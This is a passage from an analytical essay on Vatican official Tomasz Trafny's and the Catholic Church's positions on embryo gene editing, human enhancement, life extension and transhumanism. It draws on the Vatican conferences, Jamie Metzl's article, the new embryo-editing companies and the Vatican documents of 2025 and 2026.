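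Casgevy switches on a fetal form of haemoglobin that the body normally almost stops making after birth, but it does not correct the mutation. Kulkarni told the 2018 panel that his company had taken the idea from nature, since some people around the Mediterranean carry a protective mutation of this kind. The treatment therefore gives the patient an unusual genetic configuration instead of the normal one, but it is not enhancement, because it aims to relieve a disease. It meets all of Trafny's criteria, and paragraph 26 allows somatic treatment that counters the damage from a genetic fault. But patients treated by gene editing can still pass the mutation to their children, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out.

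Suppose a couple who both have sickle cell disease want a child without it. Every embryo they conceive will have the disease, so screening cannot help, and they ask a clinic to edit one. Today Trafny's concern about risk would be a strong objection to their request. CRISPR often changes some cells of an embryo and misses others, leaving a mixture biologists call a mosaic. A clinic can safely test only a few cells, so it cannot know what the rest contain.

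If researchers solved that problem, nothing in Trafny's interview seems to rule the edit out. Its aim is to prevent a disease, and a child with ordinary haemoglobin is not a new type of human being. *Dignitas personae* would still rule it out because it involves in vitro fertilisation. The official teaching is clearly stricter here than anything Trafny told SIR, but that does not mean he disagreed with it.

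The case is rare in rich countries. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples who would be all but certain to pass on one of nineteen single-gene disorders. In sub-Saharan Africa, there may be thousands of couples who would be all but certain to pass on sickle cell disease. Most other couples at risk could have their embryos screened and use a healthy one. The Church also rejects screening, because the clinic discards the other embryos. A Catholic might therefore be attracted to repairing an embryo that a clinic would otherwise discard, but the Church already objects to the in vitro fertilisation used to create it.

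If the parents wanted their embryo edited for intelligence, both Trafny's warning and paragraph 27 would apply directly. The plan would also fail in practice, because hundreds or thousands of genes influence such traits, and Egli thinks scientists could combine perhaps three to five edits in one embryo.

A single edit that lowers cholesterol for life is feasible and much harder to judge. Some healthy people have low cholesterol for genetic reasons, so the traits of a child with this edit would not make him a new type of human being. He would be designed, but to prevent heart disease. Trafny's criteria do not settle this case. *Modificare il genoma umano*, an article in the Jesuit journal *La Civiltà Cattolica*, describes the same problem with the 2008 instruction, because newer genetics seems to blur the instruction's line between therapy and enhancement.

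### The invitation to Jamie Metzl

The Council was willing to publish someone who wanted to go further. Jamie Metzl, an American technology writer who sat on the World Health Organization's advisory committee on genome editing, favours careful use of genetic enhancement. Metzl writes in *Human Genetic Engineering and the Catholic Church* that he spoke on human genetic engineering at a small Vatican conference, and that the Council's journal then asked him for an article, which it published after a delay during the pandemic.

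Metzl argued there that the rule "therapy good, enhancement bad" would not hold, because future parents might need to give their children resistance to all viruses to survive an epidemic, or a different biology to survive a changed climate. He also criticized the idea, from a 1997 UNESCO declaration, that humanity should preserve its genome as a common heritage. He said that genomes change with every birth, so only cloning could preserve them. But he also opposed a transhumanist "free-for-all", and warned of a split between genetic haves and have-nots and of a dangerous loss of diversity.

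The epidemic is a weaker example than it looks, because preventing infection already counts as therapy. The changed climate is a better example, since heat is not a disease but refusing to adapt to it might be fatal. Metzl's point that the genome changes anyway refutes the case for keeping it fixed, but not the objection to designing children, because nobody chooses a child's new mutations.

Metzl also asked the Church to weigh costs and benefits, as it does in its doctrine of just war. But that doctrine forbids the deliberate killing of innocent people whatever the benefit, and the Church applies the same rule to embryos. He made a stronger point when he noted the words "as yet" and "in its current state" in paragraph 26, which make the judgement on risk provisional. Those words do not soften the objection to in vitro fertilisation, which paragraph 22 calls "always intrinsically illicit".

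Metzl does not name Trafny. As head of the Council's science department, Trafny may well have been involved in the invitation or the article, but no document shows this, and Metzl's views are not evidence of Trafny's.

### Early debate, from He Jiankui to 2026

Trafny wanted people to ask how far to go "now, while this technique is still being developed and refined". This is difficult because governments can still control a technology while it is new but do not yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it may be too entrenched to control. Ethicists call this the Collingridge dilemma.

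In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. The girls were born in October, so their mother was probably already pregnant when Trafny spoke to SIR. A third gene-edited child was born later. A Chinese court jailed He for three years and fined him three million yuan. He says the children are healthy, but nobody has independently examined them. Trafny is not on record as commenting on the case.

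The births did not start a rush, and the organisers of the 2023 international summit on genome editing still held that nobody had shown heritable editing to be safe. But the technique kept improving. In June 2026 Egli's team reported using base editing on a cholesterol gene and the genes for fetal haemoglobin in human embryos not intended for pregnancy. The team found none of the large-scale damage it had seen with CRISPR. Most of the embryos were still mosaics, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, and they stopped developing when the researchers delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, told Zimmer that the work gave "baby improvers" a manual. In reply to similar criticism, Egli said the toxicity he had found ruled out edits without a medical need. That argument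 rests on safety, so it will weaken as the method improves.

Several companies now want to bring embryo editing to the clinic. Preventive says it is targeting serious disease, while Bootstrap Bio advertises editing for intelligence. In September, Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics, which Cathy Tie launched in March 2026 after her previous company closed, is testing its technology on cells in New York and hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

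Max Berry, a co-founder of another company, Nucleostream, was blunter at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, where he showed a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". He argued that screening already lets nearly all couples avoid serious genetic disease, so editing embryos has little medical use. If Berry is right, Trafny's plan to concentrate on the medical benefits works for somatic editing but not for embryo editing, where the main customers would be parents who want the enhanced traits Trafny warned about.

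The rules on embryo editing are patchy. For about ten years, a rider to the annual US spending bill has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves edited embryos, and the House bill for fiscal 2027 would keep it, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a hostile account, says Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal ban. The reporter Katherine Long told KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal.

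Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the American rider had "held a line" and given people time for discussion. By his account, a barrier has protected the early debate that Trafny asked for. The rider already existed when Trafny gave his interview, so he could support it and still oppose new barriers. But a country without such a rule would have to introduce a new barrier to set a limit.

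## Longer life, the mind and digital technology, 2017 to 2026

Trafny's office, the Pontifical Council for Culture, held its general assembly in Rome on 15–18 November 2017, five months before he spoke to SIR about CRISPR. The theme was "The future of humanity: new challenges to anthropology". Cardinals and bishops met theologians, philosophers and scientists, not all of them Catholic. The panels covered neuroscience and artificial intelligence as well as medicine and genetics.

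Trafny's part in the assembly is unknown. He ran the Council's science department, so he probably helped to prepare it, but the pope did not mention him in his address, nor did Cardinal Ravasi in a long interview with SIR. Ravasi was more specific about enhancement than Trafny ever was on record. He was disturbed by the prospect of interventions in the nervous system to stop athletes feeling pain or to increase people's memory. He also mentioned bionic night vision for soldiers and microchips under the skin. He feared that repairing DNA might lead to an "enhanced genotype" and even a new human phenotype, which is close to the new type of human being that Trafny warned about the following April.

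The assembly reached no definitive conclusions, but Francis (2017), in *Audience with participants in the Plenary of the Pontifical Council for Culture*, offered some principles. He said that a person is an end and not a means, that the benefits of science and technology belong to everyone, and that not everything feasible is ethically acceptable, a point he repeated in 2018. A memory drug that only the rich could afford would violate the second principle, but if every pharmacy gave the drug away, none of these principles would clearly forbid it.

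Francis also said that the basic concepts of anthropology "require further exploration". The Pontifical Council for Culture and Cura Foundation listed reflection towards "a renewed anthropology" among the aims of Trafny's department. This suggests that the department saw its work as developing an account of the human being as well as applying it to new inventions.

### The 2018 panel on lifespan

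At the April 2018 conference, a panel debated the morality of extending life. According to The Next Web, the speakers were Rabbi Edward Reichman, the Dominican priest and biologist Nicanor Austriaco, the Mormon elder Dale Renlund, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the director of the US National Institutes of Health. All five supported raising average life expectancy to 100 or 120 years. When someone asked who wanted to live to 250, only Diamandis raised his hand, saying he wanted to walk on Mars.

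Austriaco objected, saying that he believed in a life beyond this one and that the quality of a life matters more than its length. Reichman was more relaxed and expected people to live with meaning however long they lived. Renlund responded to the idea of uploading a mind to a computer by saying that having a human body is essential to being human. Trafny helped to organise the conference but was not on the panel with them, and no comment by him on its subject has been found.

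An average lifespan of 120 years would be extraordinary, although The Next Web describes the increases that everyone supported as modest. Jeanne Calment, who lived the longest verified life, died at 122. Demographers have estimated that curing every cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, so reaching an average of 120 would almost certainly require slowing ageing itself. The clergy on the panel therefore accepted a central aim of longevity research. They withheld support only from radical life extension, which means extending life far beyond the longest lifespans now known.

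Austriaco's reasons do not show at what age to stop extending life. If the hope of heaven counts against wanting to live to 250, it also counts against wanting to live to 120, and someone who was healthy at 200 would have both quality and length of life. His reasons are more convincing as advice about what to want most than as a limit on what doctors may offer.

### What Trafny said in 2021

No known text by Trafny discusses transhumanism by name, but he raised the subject in a talk at the fifth conference, held online on 6–8 May 2021. He was one of four presenters in its roundtable on "human enhancement". According to National Catholic Register's *Catholic Perspectives in Short Supply at Vatican Health Conference* (2021), he brought up the ethical problems of transhumanism and challenged scientists not to "destroy who we are" or "introduce irreversible changes in our genome". "Transhumanism"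 is the reporter's word, and the article does not list the problems he raised. Deardurff's *Who is influencing whom?* adds that the warning came at the end of a presentation and that one image showed apparent clones with identical barcodes tattooed on their necks.

Trafny's 2021 warning about irreversible changes is stricter than anything he told SIR. Nothing he said in 2018 would rule out safely editing an embryo to prevent sickle cell disease. By "our genome" he probably meant the DNA that people pass on, and if so, the warning covers that edit even though it is therapy. The warning also rests on a better reason than the phrase about a new type of human being, because a mistake that has spread through several generations is very hard to correct.

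However, whether an intervention is reversible is a separate question from whether it is an enhancement. A memory drug that wears off does not change the genome, and neither does a brain implant that a surgeon can remove. Catholic World Report's *CNA explains* welcomes the implant that lets Noland Arbaugh control a computer by thought, but raises concerns about mental privacy and the manipulation of thoughts if millions of healthy people had one. Trafny is not on record about implants. The only objection of his that would still apply to them is his warning not to destroy "who we are", and he did not say which human traits he meant.

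### The essay on dialogue

Trafny wrote his one-page essay for the Cura Foundation's newsletter after the conference. He mostly argues for cooperation, starting with the pandemic, praising joint work by public and private bodies, and ending with the links he hopes to build between institutions. His comments on digital technology are mainly about information. Instant communication kept scientists and the public up to date, he writes, but it also spread misinformation, conspiracy theories and fear.

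In the essay's two sentences on enhancement, he writes that CRISPR, artificial intelligence and "other means of human enhancement" may force people to make "hard decisions about how we change our bodies and minds", and that the quest to understand humanity will prepare them for those decisions. The word "minds" is the closest he comes to discussing neurotechnology. He does not separate therapy from enhancement, although CRISPR's approved use is to treat disease. He also does not name the hard decisions, so it is unclear from the essay whether he would refuse any enhancement.

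He proposes preparing by studying human biology, including ageing and "biological performance", together with culture, cuisine, music and religion. Combining the two would help define what it means to be human. He suggests that people in ancient times might have seen this as a search for the soul, "an essential embodiment of human reason, choice, empathy and uniqueness".

That phrase is the closest the essay comes to an account of the person, and it creates problems if read literally. Newborns and patients with advanced dementia reason very little, so they would seem to have less of a soul, and a drug that increased empathy would seem to improve the soul. The usual Catholic account avoids both results by treating the soul as the source of such abilities, not the abilities themselves. Francis (2021), in *Video Message of the Holy Father*, told the same conference that classical philosophy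 considers the soul the principle that organises the whole body and the origin of intellect, feeling and will. Trafny, a trained philosopher, certainly knew this account and may have simplified it for a newsletter.

A better definition of humanity would also not settle the decisions he has in mind. Suppose biologists, musicians and theologians agreed that forgetting is part of being human. They could still disagree about a drug that prevents it, since disease is part of being human too and few people object to curing it. They would need a reason to value forgetting, and the essay offers no way to find one.

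Trafny's other statements for the conference add little. In the press release that Catholic News World reprinted, he hoped for new partnerships for "understanding human uniqueness". But Catholic World Report quoted nearly the same sentence from the conference website, so the wording may not be his own. In the newsletter's highlights, he says that science and faith "support and inspire each other". Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, was more definite in the same pages. He named the moral conscience, which lets people tell good from bad, as one thing that makes humans unique.

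Some speakers in the Cura Foundation's newsletter highlights also had ambitious hopes for treating ageing. David Sinclair declared "We can reverse aging!" and envisaged an injection or pill that could repeatedly reset the body by a decade or more. If that worked, it could amount to radical life extension. Nir Barzilai, who studies ageing in New York, hoped regulators would approve the diabetes drug metformin for ageing itself. He said that diabetics on metformin die at a lower rate than people without diabetes, but in 2022 Matthew Keys and colleagues found no such advantage in Danish records. Trafny's essay lists ageing among the challenges that bodies face but doesn't say whether medicine should try to overcome it.

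### Criticism of the 2021 conference

More than a hundred people spoke at the conference, among them Anthony Fauci, Chelsea Clinton, the model Cindy Crawford and the heads of Pfizer and Moderna. The National Catholic Register complained that the religious segments were far shorter than the others and mentioned the Catholic faith only vaguely. Most of the talks were recorded in advance, so journalists could not ask questions. Nobody corrected the alternative-medicine advocate Deepak Chopra when he described souls as forms of a single universal consciousness.

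The organisers also gave a "Pontifical Hero Award" to Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, and his team. Trafny defended the award, saying that Moderna had reacted to the emergency "without thinking first about the money". Deardurff replied that the company's revenue rose from $60 million to $800 million in 2020. High revenue does not prove a bad motive, but the press release names Moderna among the conference's financial supporters, and an award to a sponsor looks bad regardless. Two other supporters, Celularity and Sorrento Therapeutics, also had executives on the programme. The Council had faced a similar complaint over NeoStem.

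The Register asked Trafny why nobody had raised the use of cell lines from aborted fetuses in vaccine research. He answered that drug companies "perfectly know" the Church's position. "No one cares today about our condemnations," he said, and the organisers wanted to show that the Church could be part of the discussion. He also pointed out that the pope, Ravasi and Parolin had all addressed the conference.

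His answer is reasonable for abortion, because the Church's opposition is well known, but it is much weaker for enhancement. Few scientists could say what the Church teaches about a safe memory drug, so they would learn nothing from its silence. Trafny did discuss enhancement, though, and the Register called that roundtable arguably the best opportunity to present Church teaching. Deardurff's request for a fuller explanation of why transhumanist uses of gene editing are wrong is fair, because a scientist who does not already agree needs more than a warning.

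Thomas McGovern, a Catholic physician who had attended earlier conferences, told Deardurff that the most helpful conversations had happened outside the conference rooms, which the online format made impossible. He wanted more Catholic scientists to take part but did not ask the Vatican to stop inviting secular ones. Archbishop Carlo Maria Viganò, whom the Vatican excommunicated for schism in 2024, rejected the whole event. The Washington Times (2021) quoted his conspiracy theory that the Holy See had become a servant of "Masonic globalism".

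### The argument from Catholic anthropology

A fuller Catholic case would begin with the body. Francis told the 2021 conference that "we do not simply have a body; we are a body", and that this will remain true in the resurrection. If so, a computer running a copy of a dead woman's mind would not be that woman. Stephen Umbrello, a researcher at the University of Turin, argues in *Defying Death*, in the National Catholic Register, that such a copy could never duplicate her soul.

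Some transhumanists reply that a person is a pattern of information, which a suitable machine could carry as well as a brain can. One objection that doesn't depend on theology is that if two machines each ran a copy, the copies would soon have different experiences, and they could not both be the woman who died. The Catholic claim about the body is therefore a strong argument against uploading as a way to survive death. It is a weak argument against enhancements that leave people in their bodies, because if we are our bodies, a stronger heart improves us. Trafny does not make this claim about the body in any known statement.

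Catholics also hold that dignity does not grow with ability, because it is a free gift and not "something we have constructed or acquired", as the International Theological Commission writes. This belief rules out contempt for unenhanced people but not enhancement itself. Trafny is not on record as saying that dignity does not grow with ability either. He speaks of human uniqueness, but humans could differ from every other animal and still be unequal in worth to one another.

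The remaining claim is that endless earthly life would not fulfil anyone. In *Catholic Perspectives on Human Biotechnological Enhancement*, Biggins and Pinsent see some similarity between how Catholics and supporters of enhancement talk about transcendence. Michael Baggot, a priest who teaches bioethics in Rome, considers the resemblance misleading. He told the National Catholic Register that extreme longevity is "a sad substitute for the promise of eternal life" and might weaken people's sense that their time is limited. The moral theologian Charles Camosy added that life is a gift from God, so people are its stewards, not its owners.

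None of this makes a longer life bad. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told the same newspaper that "there's nothing wrong with extending human life". Baggot's best practical example is that parents should sometimes give up ideal sleep to care for a crying baby. That is a good objection to an all-consuming regime like that of the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who takes around fifty supplement pills a day, but it would not apply to an injection needed once every ten years. Trafny is not on record as contrasting longevity with eternal life.

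To conclude from these claims that scientists must leave "who we are" alone, a Catholic would also have to identify features of human nature and show that nobody should alter them, even safely and with consent. Trafny assumed that such features exist but did not identify them.

### The case for improvement

Metzl is not a transhumanist, but in his article for the Council's journal he argues, as transhumanists do, that people have always struggled against nature, with fire, tools, farming and medicine. Disease and drought are natural, he adds, and everyone thinks it right to fight them. At the 2021 conference he said that work on ageing was not about living forever but about "unlocking human potential".

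Nick Bostrom, another defender of enhancement, argued in 2005 that human dignity and the dignity of enhanced "posthumans" are compatible. In an essay published by DISF, an Italian centre for the study of science and faith, Ravasi credits Bostrom and David Pearce with launching the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

Both replies successfully answer the objections they address. An intervention is not wrong merely because it is unnatural, and if dignity does not rise with ability, there is no reason to think that enhancement would lower it. Camosy's point about stewardship needs a different answer. He objects to people treating their lives as their own property, to lengthen or end as they please. But a steward may improve what he looks after, as a farmer does when he drains a wet field. Stewardship therefore gives Catholics a reason to reject reckless or vain enhancements, but not all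 enhancements.

Metzl's article is also relevant to Trafny's warning about the genome. It cites a German ethics council's 2019 conclusion that the human germline has no "categorical inviolability". The council found no absolute reason to forbid editing when, for example, both prospective parents have cystic fibrosis. The difficulty of reversing an edit would still be a strong reason against it, but a doctor would have to weigh that risk against the child's illness. The Church's separate objection to in vitro fertilisation would remain.

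### The Vatican documents of 2025 and 2026

Later Vatican texts supply some of what Trafny left out. *Antiqua et nova* (January 2025), a joint note on artificial intelligence by the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the successor to Trafny's Council, rejected the idea that a person's worth depends on skills or achievements. It said that dignity remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old person. This position avoids the difficulty in Trafny's description of the soul.

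The International Theological Commission, which advises the doctrinal office, discussed transhumanism at length in *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (March 2026). Its reports are not themselves Church teaching, although Leo XIV approved the publication of this one. The Commission distinguishes transhumanism, which aims to perfect human beings, from posthumanism, the view that the human form may not be worth preserving. It calls the transhumanist quest for immortality a presumption "both naive and arrogant".

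That verdict applies better to Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who expects people to live for thousands of years, than to someone who wants a few more healthy decades. The Commission also accuses transhumanists of a "naively uncritical" view of technology, which does not fit the Transhumanist Declaration's call for research into risks. But the Commission also warns against resigning ourselves to "all the limitations and fragilities of life", so its position leaves room for therapy and perhaps for some enhancement.

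Trafny preferred to invite scientists and question them, while the Commission passed judgement on a movement. The Commission also urged caution for a reason Trafny had not given, that identity is a gift each person receives and then freely shapes, starting from the body. Calling identity a gift does not settle how much of it a person may reshape, because someone who takes a drug to sharpen his memory could say that he is making good use of what he received.

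According to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026 continues the trend of warning about transhumanism and posthumanism, though most of it concerns the risks of artificial intelligence. Leo wants to "disarm" AI, by which he means "preventing it from dominating humanity" and opening it to "discussion and debate". Trafny had spent ten years organising discussions of that kind. Leo also wants to free technology from "monopolistic control". That subject would have been awkward to raise at conferences partly funded by technology and drug companies.
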